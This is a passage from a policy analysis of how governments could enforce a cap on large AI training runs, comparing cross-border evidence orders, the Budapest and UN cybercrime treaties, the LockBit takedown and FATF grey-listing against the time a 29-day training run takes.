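The EU has gone further and made direct orders binding on providers. *The EU E-Evidence Regulation* (de La Chapelle and Francis, 2023), a guide to the new law, says that MLA treaties suit neither the volume of modern requests nor the time limits of investigations. Since August 18, 2026, an authority in one member state has been able to send a production order directly to a provider's designated office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide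 turnover.

The e-Evidence Regulation applies in every EU member state except Denmark. It covers companies that offer services in the EU, including American ones, wherever they keep the data. Authorities can ask for subscriber details in any criminal investigation. They can normally ask for the contents of an account, which would include training logs and weights, only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. Britain is outside the EU and cannot use the system.

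The Regulation covers cloud providers if storing data is a defining part of their service. A company that rents out bare chips by the hour might argue that storage is incidental. The Regulation generally directs investigators to approach the business that controls the data before the cloud company that hosts it. In an AI case, this would mean warning the suspect. Investigators can go directly to the host if approaching the business might damage the investigation, as they presumably would here.

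The state where the provider has its representative can sometimes object to an order, for example because the conduct is not a crime there. It normally cannot object if the offence took place in the state issuing the order and the suspect lives there. Without an agreement between the EU and the United States, American law may forbid an American provider to disclose what European law requires. The provider can raise the conflict, and a court in the issuing state then decides whether to uphold the order, which could take far longer than ten days.

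The eight-hour deadline applies to imminent threats to someone's life or safety, including those arising from an attack on critical infrastructure. A prosecutor could argue that a banned training run is such a threat, but many judges would probably find the danger too remote, especially if nobody yet knew what the model could do. The system is too new for there to be figures on how often authorities use it or how quickly companies respond.

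### Racing a 29-day training run

Whether any of these routes is fast enough depends on how long the offence takes. The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A thousand of them at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, compared with about three weeks at 50%.

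| Route | Time to get the data | Share of a 29-day run completed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| MLA request to the United States (2013 average) | About 10 months | Whole run, ten times over |
| MLA generally (2014 estimate) | 6 to 24 months | Whole run, 6 to 25 times over |
| European Investigation Order | Up to about 120 days | Whole run, four times over |
| EU production order | 10 days | 34% |
| British order under the CLOUD Act agreement | 7 days by default | 24% |
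| Australian order, fastest reported | 3 days | 10% |
| EU emergency order | 8 hours | 1% |

The last column assumes that investigators send the request when training begins, but in practice they will send it later. If they first suspect something on day 20, a company that takes the full ten days will answer after the run has ended. The three-day and seven-day figures also exclude the time it takes to persuade a judge and prepare the order.

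Investigators have less time when a developer uses more chips. Ten thousand H100s would finish the same run in under three days, and only the emergency order could return data before the end. A hundred would need almost ten months, about as long as the average mutual legal assistance request took in 2013. This is a practical argument for limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, as the MIRI draft does, because a run on a cluster that small would take so long that even the slowest legal procedure could return evidence before it ended.

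A higher threshold helps less than it seems to, because a company can use more chips. A thousand H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the American bill, but a company that could afford ten thousand would again need only 29 days.

### Convicting a developer and stopping a run

Waiting ten months for evidence may be acceptable when the goal is a conviction. Fraud trials often begin years after the fraud, and the logs of a finished run are just as convincing later, as long as somebody preserved them.

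Billing records alone would seldom be enough. The 29-day run uses about 700,000 chip-hours, and a bill for that amount shows only that the customer could have exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The chips might instead have run an existing model for paying users, or sat idle for much of the month. Prosecutors would want the training logs, which record the model's size and how much data it processed. They could often do without the weights, and there is good reason not to send these abroad unnecessarily, since each copy made for a foreign court is another that somebody could steal.

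Stopping a run requires less proof but much more speed. The cloud company can switch off the chips, and so can the police in the country where the chips are, if their law allows it. A production order under the CLOUD Act agreement or the e-Evidence Regulation cannot stop a run, because it only compels a company to disclose data. Britain could use mutual legal assistance (MLA) to ask another state to seize the equipment, but MLA requests are slow.

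An informal warning would usually work better. Under the Budapest Convention, one state's police can send information to another's without waiting for a request. The receiving police can then open their own investigation and get a local court order, and the original tip does not have to be admissible at trial. In the Council of Europe's survey, the United States reported sharing information this way all the time and Germany daily, while France, Japan and Estonia were among those that did so rarely or never. The method also works only if the receiving country has its own AI limit and wants to enforce it. The British bill's limits on sharing what inspectors find could also restrict these warnings.

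Britain's wiretaps suggest that direct access to companies can help before a crime is complete. The British government credited its agreement with the United States with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024 and identifying 41 threats to life. Salgado notes that nobody has published the share of requests that produced anything useful, so the system's efficiency is hard to judge. Investigators also had to know whose communications they wanted before asking for them. In an AI case, the company renting out the chips would probably be the first to notice a suspicious customer.

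## What has the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime achieved?

The Budapest Convention is the closest thing to an international criminal law for a technology. It opened for signature in November 2001 and had 82 parties by June 2026, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). China, Russia and India have never joined.

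According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), parties to the treaty must make certain conduct a crime, give their investigators certain powers over electronic evidence, and help one another.

### Offences, powers and cooperation

The ILOVEYOU worm shows why the common offences matter. In May 2000 it spread by email to millions of computers around the world. Investigators soon traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila. The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program, so prosecutors tried charges meant for credit card fraud, then dropped them. Dual criminality also ruled out extradition. The Philippines passed a law against hacking within weeks, too late to apply to de Guzman, and joined the Convention in 2018.

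Every party to the treaty must outlaw hacking into computers, damaging data or systems, computer fraud and a few other acts. Police must also be able to have data preserved, compel companies to produce it, search computers and, for serious offences, intercept communications. Most of these powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, including murder.

The third part, on cooperation, requires parties to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime, but its extradition article covers only the treaty's own offences. If a state refuses to extradite a suspect for one of those offences because of nationality, it must, if asked, put the case to its own prosecutors, which is a form of the duty to extradite or prosecute. The treaty's offences do not include carrying out a banned training run. If Britain passed its AI bill, its police could therefore use the evidence rules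 at once, subject to dual criminality (the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries), but the Convention would not help them extradite suspects.

Governments can add offences to the convention by protocol, and they have done so once. The First Additional Protocol opened for signature in January 2003 and covers racist and xenophobic material distributed through computers. After more than 23 years, only 38 of the convention's 82 parties have joined it, and neither the United States nor Britain has signed it. The US Constitution protects much of the speech that the protocol covers. An AI protocol would face different objections, but it too would bind only the states that accepted it.

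### Preserving data before a suspect deletes it

A preservation request keeps data safe until a state can formally request it. The company holding the data does not hand anything over at this stage. The data must stay available for at least 60 days and, once the formal request arrives, until the state that received it makes a decision.

Because preservation reveals so little, states generally cannot require dual criminality before preserving data. The exception is for crimes outside the treaty's list, which would include an AI offence. For these crimes, a state may reserve the right to refuse preservation if it expects to refuse the later request for the data because dual criminality is lacking. A country without an AI limit could then refuse even to preserve the training logs.

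Parties can send requests through the 24/7 network, for which each party names a contact point that is always on duty. The contact points give technical advice, arrange for data to be preserved, and help to collect evidence or locate suspects. The Council of Europe maintains a directory that lists each office's languages and instructions. Its *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) records 12 updated versions of the directory. These updates matter because an urgent request can't get through on an out-of-date phone number.

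The convention's 24/7 contact network already covers electronic evidence of any criminal offence, so governments would not have to build another one for AI. They would need to teach staff to recognise a training log and tell them which cloud companies to call. But preserving data only saves a record of a training run and does not stop it.

### Reaching data abroad without asking

Article 32 lets police in one party to the convention access data stored in another without that state's permission if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily.

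If an engineer at the Manchester company is authorised to disclose its training logs and consents to do so, British police could read them even if the server is in Virginia. The cloud company could not normally consent on the customer's behalf, according to guidance from the treaty's committee. The article is therefore of little use unless someone inside the company wants to help.

### The Second Additional Protocol

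The parties negotiated the Second Additional Protocol because the ordinary ways of getting evidence from other countries were too slow. It would let police order a provider in another country to identify an account holder, such as someone who rented a thousand chips. Police would still need to make a formal request for the logs and model weights. The provider would normally have 30 days to identify the account holder, so a 29-day training run could finish before it answered.

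The protocol also provides for joint investigation teams, testimony by video and faster help in emergencies. An emergency must involve an imminent risk to someone's life or safety, as it must under the EU's eight-hour rule.

The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, by Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. Signing commits a government to very little. Ratifying usually requires changing national law first, and 30 to 40 countries were still doing that at the end of 2025.

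### How far national laws have changed

The best evidence of what the Convention has achieved is in national cybercrime laws, which the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) tracks for all 193 UN members.

| Number of states | January 2013 | January 2018 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime offences largely in place | 70 | 93 | 134 |
| Investigative powers largely in place | 50 | 74 | 104 |
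| Used the Convention as a guideline or source | 124 | 142 | 164 |
| Party, signatory or invited to join | 57 | 71 | 97 |

Many more states have most of the convention's offences in their law than have joined it, so the text has served as a model law for many states outside it. Some of those states would have outlawed hacking anyway, though nobody can say how many. But without a common text they would probably have defined it in more varied ways, making dual criminality harder to establish.

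The survey comes from the Council of Europe, which promotes the treaty and calls the survey "cursory". A state can count as having the offences largely in place even if its laws don't fully match the Convention. Some governments leave draft laws pending for years, and others pass a law but never issue the regulations needed to apply it. States have adopted investigative powers more slowly than offences. In Asia, 12 of 42 states had these powers largely in place at the end of 2025, one fewer than in 2018.

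States have been slow to adopt the Convention, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI limit soon. More than eleven years after it opened for signature, only 36% of states had written most of its offences into their law. Kiribati, a small country with outside help, still needed three and a half years to join. It began its reform in December 2020, passed a law in July 2022 and joined the treaty in June 2024.

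### Whether states answer requests

The evidence on cooperation is much weaker. In its account of the treaty's achievements, the Council of Europe describes "extensive use" of the 24/7 network and calls the benefit of the relationships between practitioners "immeasurable". Nobody seems to have measured that benefit, and the account does not give the number of requests, the share that succeeded or the usual time to a reply.

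The treaty committee's own review in 2014 was more critical and found long delays and poor record-keeping. The parties acknowledged that the original arrangements had not kept up when they negotiated the Second Protocol. Police value the network, and calling the right office is plainly better than sending a letter to a ministry. But a government that wanted to copy the network for AI could not tell from published figures whether a preservation request typically takes hours or weeks.

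### Whether there is less crime

The Council of Europe itself says that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to prosecutions or court decisions, partly because police powers stop at the border. According to the subtitle of Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime. Growth alone does not show that the treaty failed, since far more of the world's business is online than in 2001, and there might have been even more crime without the treaty.

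*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang, estimates the treaty's effect on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it fails. It uses records from 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Attacks fell by at least 11.8% in countries that enforced the Convention. The paper found no similar fall in countries that had opted out of some of the Convention's duties to cooperate, and it found signs that attackers moved to targets elsewhere.

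This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one type of attack almost two decades ago, when the treaty had far fewer parties. Displacement is also a worse problem for AI. Websites in a protected country benefit when attackers choose victims elsewhere, but a dangerous model trained elsewhere may threaten everybody.

### Operation Cronos

Police increasingly attack the equipment of cybercriminals they cannot arrest. The best-known example is Operation Cronos, against the ransomware group LockBit. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. LockBit's core team maintained the software and a website, while outside criminals, called affiliates, carried out the attacks and paid the team a share of the ransoms. American prosecutors say the group attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected about $500 million.

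In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), working with the FBI and other forces, took over LockBit's systems after months of covert work inside them. ITPro's *LockBit takedown is a huge win for law enforcement* reports that they took the platform affiliates used to run attacks, the site where the group published stolen files, and the source code. They also seized the group's tool for stealing data, which ran on infrastructure in three countries, and 28 servers belonging to affiliates, according to Police Professional's *NCA leads global operation to disrupt ‘world’s most harmful cybercrime group’*. They obtained decryption keys too, so some victims could recover their files without paying.

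Police made few arrests, detaining one suspect in Poland and another in Ukraine. Value the Markets' *Law enforcement agencies disrupt prolific ransomware group LockBit* reported that the United States had by then charged five people, two of whom were in custody, one in Canada and one in America. In May 2024 American prosecutors identified the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian living in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. The offer of up to $10 million for information about the leader did not lead to his extradition.

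People who lived or travelled elsewhere were easier to arrest. In a later phase of the operation, announced in October 2024, authorities arrested four more people and seized nine servers, according to MSSP Alert's *Global LockBit Crackdown Leads to Server Sequestration, Arrests*. Those arrested included a suspected developer, two affiliates and the administrator of a hosting service. Israel arrested another alleged developer, Rostislav Panev, and surrendered him to the United States in March 2025.

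In February 2024 the head of the NCA said, "As of today, LockBit are locked out" (World Economic Forum, *LockBit*, 2024). The group had a new website within a week but did not return to its former size. In May the agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and its active affiliates from 194 to 69. Some of the victims listed on the new site were old or invented, which suggests that the group was trying to look stronger than it was.

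The police had also damaged LockBit's reputation. They posted messages to affiliates on the group's platform and revealed that it had kept the data of some victims who had paid to have it deleted. Affiliates had good reason to worry that others were reading their messages, and many left. Some joined other ransomware groups, so the fall in LockBit's attacks overstates the fall in crime. In September 2025 LockBit released a fifth version of its software, and the security firm Check Point found about a dozen organisations that the group had attacked that month.

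The LockBit seizure partly substituted for arrests for more than a year, but the people who could rebuild the business remained free and eventually rebuilt it. Megaupload, a huge public website that needed its own address and many servers, disappeared when American authorities took its domain names. LockBit was easier to rebuild because it needed only a copy of its software, a few rented machines and some willing criminals.

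Seizing an AI developer's hardware would do more damage during training, when the developer is like Megaupload, than afterwards, when it is more like LockBit. Replacing a thousand seized H100s would be expensive, and a buyer under investigation might struggle to find a seller. A seizure mid-run could cause a long delay, especially if police also took the saved copies of the unfinished model. Once training is over, anyone who has kept the weights can start again on much less hardware, as LockBit could after losing its servers and source code.

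Cronos also depended on the servers being in countries willing to seize them. The Budapest Convention may have mattered less, since New Zealand took part in the operation but did not join the convention until 2025. Police forces that already trusted one another could evidently work together without it.

### The rival treaty from the United Nations

Russia helped to draft the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts. Its stated objection was that Article 32 violated national sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the treaty's committee, argues in Just Security that Russia really wanted state control over information and had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime. His former post gives him a stake, but Russia's proposals support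 his view, since they included offences such as extremism and incitement to "subversive" activities.

Other governments had their own reasons to want a UN treaty. A state that did not help negotiate the Budapest Convention can join only if the existing parties agree to invite it. Many developing countries suffer heavily from cybercrime and resent rules that richer countries wrote. Agusman and Rosandry (2026) urge Indonesia to ratify the UN text partly because the country helped write it (*Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*).

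The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by December 4, 2026, but only three had ratified it, and that it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The signatories include China, Russia, India and Britain, but not the United States.

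The UN cybercrime convention disappointed Russia. Seger notes that negotiators copied its core offences, powers and cooperation rules from the Budapest Convention and rejected most of Russia's other proposals. This gives states outside the Budapest Convention a similar set of tools, although the UN convention omits the faster ones in Budapest's Second Protocol.

Even the first three states to ratify have accepted different duties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Qatar rejects the three articles on sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images shared without consent. Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. Vietnam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with parties that do the same. An AI agreement that allowed such reservations could have many members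 but few offences that all of them recognise.

Human rights groups object mainly to the breadth of the UN cybercrime treaty. The EFF, an American digital rights organisation, points out that states can use it to share evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law, even if the crime has nothing to do with hacking. A government that imprisons critics for that long could therefore ask other countries for a dissident's emails. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) says that democratic negotiators removed some of the worst proposed offences but that the treaty is still deeply flawed.

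Supporters reply that it contains more safeguards than earlier UN crime treaties. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, emphasises in *International cooperation against cybercrime* that the text provides for independent review and effective remedies and lets states refuse requests that would breach human rights. Iran, with Russia's support, tried and failed to have safeguards voted out. If an authoritarian state requests a dissident's emails, the right to refuse may protect the dissident when the emails are in Germany, but not when they are in another authoritarian state that is willing to hand them over.

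The UN treaty's breadth, which worries critics, would help enforce an AI limit. The main offences in the British AI bill would easily count as serious crimes under the treaty, even though the treaty never mentions training runs. Once it took effect, Britain could ask any other party for electronic evidence, again subject to dual criminality. If China ratified it, Britain would have a formal route to evidence there, which the Budapest Convention does not offer.

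### Agreeing on the offence

Some governments already want AI offences in the UN cybercrime treaty. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024, it also promised talks on a protocol that could add crimes, as a compromise with states that wanted the treaty to cover more of them. A meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate the protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China proposes to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia proposes a much longer list of offences, which includes the criminal use of AI.

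These proposals concern what people do with AI, whereas limits on AI development would punish people for building it. Several governments have urged restraint in creating new offences. Norway opposes them where technology does not materially change the conduct, and Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a real gap. A ban on large training runs would pass both tests more easily than a ban on AI-generated falsehoods, because training has no older equivalent and no treaty in force prohibits it. Getting such different governments to agree on where to set the limit would be much harder.

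The convention's negotiators had an easier starting point than negotiators of AI limits would have now. The United States had outlawed hacking in the 1980s and Britain in 1990, and in 1989 the Council of Europe had recommended a common list of computer crimes. The treaty then spread offences that already existed in its main drafters' laws. The British and American bills on AI define the forbidden system differently, and neither is law. Governments could appoint contact points for AI within months, perhaps using the existing network. But an officer warned about a training run could do little unless the run was illegal in that officer's own country.

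## Does pressure from the Financial Action Task Force change what states do?

Without a treaty, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has induced nearly every government in the world, including many reluctant ones, to write its standards into national law. The G7 countries and several smaller partners founded it in 1989, at first to work against drug profits. It now has 38 member states and territories, including Russia, whose membership is suspended. Nine regional bodies apply its standards to almost all other countries and territories. China and India are both FATF members, but neither has joined the Budapest Convention, which binds only governments that choose to join.

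FATF relies on other governments and on banks to react to the evaluations and lists it publishes, because it cannot fine a government or order a bank to close an account.

### From a bad evaluation to the grey list

Under FATF's standards, called the 40 Recommendations, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, give investigators the power to freeze and confiscate assets, and help one another across borders. Gatekeepers, mainly banks, do much of the daily work. A bank must check who its customers are, find out who ultimately owns a company that wants an account, and report suspicious transactions.

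Until recently, each country faced an evaluation about once a decade. A team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, first compares the country's laws with the Recommendations. The team then visits to judge whether the laws work in practice, and rates the country high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. The government can dispute the draft before FATF's members approve it.

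A country with poor enough results normally gets a year of observation to fix the problems. In the last round, a country entered this process if it was rated moderate or low on nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low. If the government does too little in that year, FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts the country on the grey list. To get off the list, the country has to complete the plan and pass an on-site check. FATF's members decide on listings by consensus at meetings in February, June and October.

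South Africa went through the whole procedure. Its evaluation, published in October 2021, was harsh. In December 2022 the government amended five laws at once, but FATF listed the country two months later because many of the remaining failings were in how the laws were applied, such as too few investigations of serious laundering. South Africa worked through 22 action items and left the list in October 2025, on the same day as Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso. Agence Europe's *FATF removes Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa from its list* mentions better tools for detecting laundering in South Africa and better coordination between agencies in Nigeria.

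South Africa took four years to go from a bad report to a clean one. That delay may be acceptable for banking supervision, but a state that tolerated banned 29-day training runs could let dozens finish in that time.

### Who is on the lists

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 states and territories in June. On October 30 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the list and left its separate black list unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

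| List | States and territories after October 30, 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black list | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures, which can mean restricting or ending financial dealings |
| Black list | Myanmar | Closer checks on customers and transactions |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | No special restrictions |

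Vietnam shows how slowly a listed government can move. FATF put it on its grey list in June 2023. In June 2026 a deputy prime minister signed a national action plan to carry out the government's commitments (Lecourrier.vn, *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent*, 2026). Four months later FATF warned the country about its slow progress (The Star, *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes*, 2026).

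A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. It puts more weight on whether laws work, and making laws work is harder than passing them. FATF has published its reports on Canada (FATF, 2026), which evaluators visited in November 2025, and the United States (FATF, 2026), which they visited in March.

### How banks react

FATF's (2026) definition of the grey list includes no instruction to stop doing business with a listed country, so any financial damage depends on how other governments and banks respond.

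Some governments turn the list into legal duties. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which mostly follows FATF's, and European banks must apply extra scrutiny to customers from those countries. In 2025 it added Monaco, Kenya, Venezuela and seven others, according to The Brussels Times' *Money laundering*. Britain narrowed its rules on June 30, 2026. Its firms used to owe extra checks on customers from countries on either FATF list, but now only the black list triggers them automatically, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains. British banks must still look harder at any customer they consider high-risk for other reasons.

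*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes how a bank weighs the fees it earns from a client against the cost of checks and the risk that a regulator will punish it later. In 2014, for example, American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions.

The checks are also expensive. A British bank told researchers that enhanced checks on a correspondent account, which one bank holds for another so that the second can make payments abroad, could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a relationship that usually cost no more than £2,400. Many accounts aren't worth keeping at that price. Closing them to avoid the trouble, known as de-risking, can cut off people and companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

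### How much money stays away

Researchers disagree about how often this happens after a grey-listing. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) and the economists Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) used international banking statistics. Collin and his co-authors counted payments on SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. Two later studies looked at capital flows more broadly: *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), for the Inter-American Development Bank.

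| Study | Data | Result after grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Balakina and co-authors | Annual bank flows, 126 countries (29 listed), 2000–2015 | No fall in inflows; some rise in outflows |
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly SWIFT payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Bank inflows, 39 countries (10 listed), 2010–2015 | Inflows about 16% lower |
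| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows, 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, 2000–2017 | Inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital flows, bank transactions and currency trading | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP; 40–70% recovery after delisting |

For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF estimate means that about $1.9 billion less comes in during a quarter, while the newer estimate means $325 million to $650 million less. The larger drop would be a serious shock, while the smaller one would hurt but a government might be able to withstand it.

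It is hard to tell whether a FATF listing itself drives investors away, because FATF lists countries with weak institutions and investors may avoid them for the same reason. To address this, Kida and Paetzold collected many other possible explanations, such as American interest rates, economic growth and exchange rates. They used lasso, a machine learning method, to select the ones that mattered, and then estimated the effect of listing after accounting for them.

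Lagarda and Verastegui used a similar method, but also compared capital flows just before and just after FATF published its decision. Courts and supervision do not suddenly get worse on the day of a FATF meeting, so a sharp drop at that point probably comes from the announcement. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. By design, the estimate excludes money that left earlier, as news of a bad evaluation spread, which may explain part of the gap between the two capital-flow studies' results.

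In their IMF study, Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell sharply around the listing and then rebounded, perhaps because investors overreacted at first. A dip of a few quarters could easily disappear in the yearly figures that Balakina and her co-authors used. Such a short dip would also mean that the pressure fades while the country is still on the list. Kida and Paetzold checked whether the money had moved into unrecorded channels and found a slight rise there, much too small to explain the fall.

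If only 40–70% of the lost inflow returns after delisting, a government has good reason to avoid being listed, but once listed, it gains less from finishing the reforms than it lost from the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the incomplete recovery to correspondent accounts, which a bank can close quickly but has to spend money to reopen.

### Do governments comply because of the markets?

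Morse calls the mechanism market enforcement. Banks and investors use the grey list as an easy guide to risk and cut their exposure to the countries on it. Local banks then find foreign money more expensive and press their government to satisfy FATF. In this account, states that depend more on foreign capital should respond more readily. Morse also found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF wanted.

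Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) reran the banking analysis with more complete records of the lists and newer statistical methods, and the effect disappeared. They found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. To explain this, they looked at how banks choose clients. A bank may have to consult dozens or even hundreds of lists, which often conflict, and it can buy a detailed, up-to-date profile of an individual client from a specialist company. Knowing that the client's country has "strategic deficiencies" adds little to such a profile.

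They think states comply anyway because everyone believes that a listing is ruinous. They call this belief a "rational myth" because the procedure looks technical and rigorous, so governments assume it has the consequences it appears designed to have. Reforms made for this reason tend to be ceremonial, meaning that a government passes the law FATF asked for but does not make banks follow it.

The timing evidence favours Morse. A drop on the publication date would be hard to explain if banks ignored the list. Lagarda and Verastegui, who knew of the earlier null result, found this drop using several kinds of data. They also found that the losses were concentrated in developing countries and in economies open to trade and foreign capital, where market enforcement should be strongest.

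The SWIFT data fit less well with the idea that fear of strict regulators drives banks away. Collin and colleagues did not find that payments fell most from countries with strict regulators, as that idea implies. Instead, payments were more likely to fall when they came from countries with weak controls of their own. Collin and colleagues also found little sign of an effect on trade. The number of payments may have fallen without much loss of business, for example if customers combined several small transfers into one.

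So grey-listing probably costs states money, but less than Morse's original figure suggested and less than many governments seem to fear. Nobody has shown that the amount lost determines how fast a state reforms. Both accounts can be partly right, because a minister facing a possible listing has to act on a forecast of the damage, which may be too high.

Britain's change of rules makes it possible to test why British banks withdrew from grey-listed countries. If they withdrew mainly because the law required expensive checks, they should start to return now that it no longer does. If they stay away, their own view of the risk was the main reason.

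Whatever the reason, most listed states finish their action plans. Of the 19 jurisdictions that Kida and Paetzold show on the grey list in February 2021, 16 had been removed by June 2026. Syria and Yemen, both devastated by civil war, remained on it, and Myanmar had moved to the black list. FATF had less success with Iran. It suspended countermeasures in 2016 in return for promised reforms, then restored them in full in 2020 because Iran had not enacted the reforms. Iran and North Korea were already under heavy sanctions and had little access to foreign banks left to lose.

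### Laws in force and laws in use

A country's reforms may not last after it leaves the list. Vietnam, Kenya and Nepal came off in 2014, Angola in 2016, and Bosnia and Iraq in 2018, but all six are back on it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and others, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, and these six cases seem to fit that pattern. A kinder explanation is that FATF raised its standards in the meantime and began to judge results as well as laws.

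FATF's own figures show a wide gap between passing laws and getting results. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 Recommendations into law, up from 36% a decade earlier. But 97% of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed were rated only low or moderate at preventing money laundering through banks and other private firms. About half had adequate laws on company ownership, and only 9% were getting adequate results.

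Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) ran an experiment to test whether firms follow FATF's standards in practice. Posing as consultants, they emailed firms around the world that set up companies for clients, sending more than 7,000 emails that asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Under FATF's standards, the firms should have demanded proof of identity, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents.

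Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. FATF's rich members had demanded stricter behaviour from small islands than they got from their own firms. Several of the havens had been on FATF's first blacklist in 2000, so pressure may well have changed what firms there did, as well as what the law required.

The United States has improved since then and slipped back. FATF's evaluators gave it the lowest rating for ownership transparency in 2016. In 2021 Congress passed a law that made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, partly to meet international standards. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, before the requirement had been fully enforced. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a blog post by a writer on offshore finance (Pycraft 2026), the 2026 evaluation again rates the country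 low on this point and places it in enhanced follow-up, which means more frequent reports to FATF. The United States is not on the grey list, and one bad rating would not put any country there. But American officials can evidently reverse a reform without much fear of what banks will do.

### How much criminal money the system catches

None of the studies of capital flows measures crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern pressure on governments and do not show whether money laundering fell.

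The available estimates indicate that authorities intercept very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that they seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that authorities in the EU ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014.

Ronald Pol (2020), a New Zealand researcher, combined figures of this kind into the best-known attack on the whole system. He estimated that authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion a year from some $3 trillion of criminal income, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times the amount recovered. Pol also complains that FATF grades countries on activities, such as how many reports banks file, and hardly checks whether crime has fallen.

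Defenders of the system reply that it has purposes other than confiscation. Bank records help to convict people of fraud, corruption and terrorism even when the money is gone. Criminals also have to pay launderers a fee, and some may give up a scheme because they cannot get the proceeds into a bank. Pol's ratio includes none of these effects. His cost figure is also doubtful, because banks would check many customers anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

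The estimate of criminal income is even weaker, because criminals do not report what they earn. But the error would have to be huge to change the conclusion. If criminals earned half as much as Pol assumed, the recovery rate would still be only 0.2%. The argument about deterrence is more serious, and neither side can settle it. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), who study financial crime, concluded that nobody could properly evaluate the system with the data governments collected.

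Little has changed since. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report on an October meeting of about 170 officials, bankers, researchers and campaigners, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and acknowledges that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured". FATF did tighten its rules on recovering assets in 2023, acknowledging that the amounts recovered matter.

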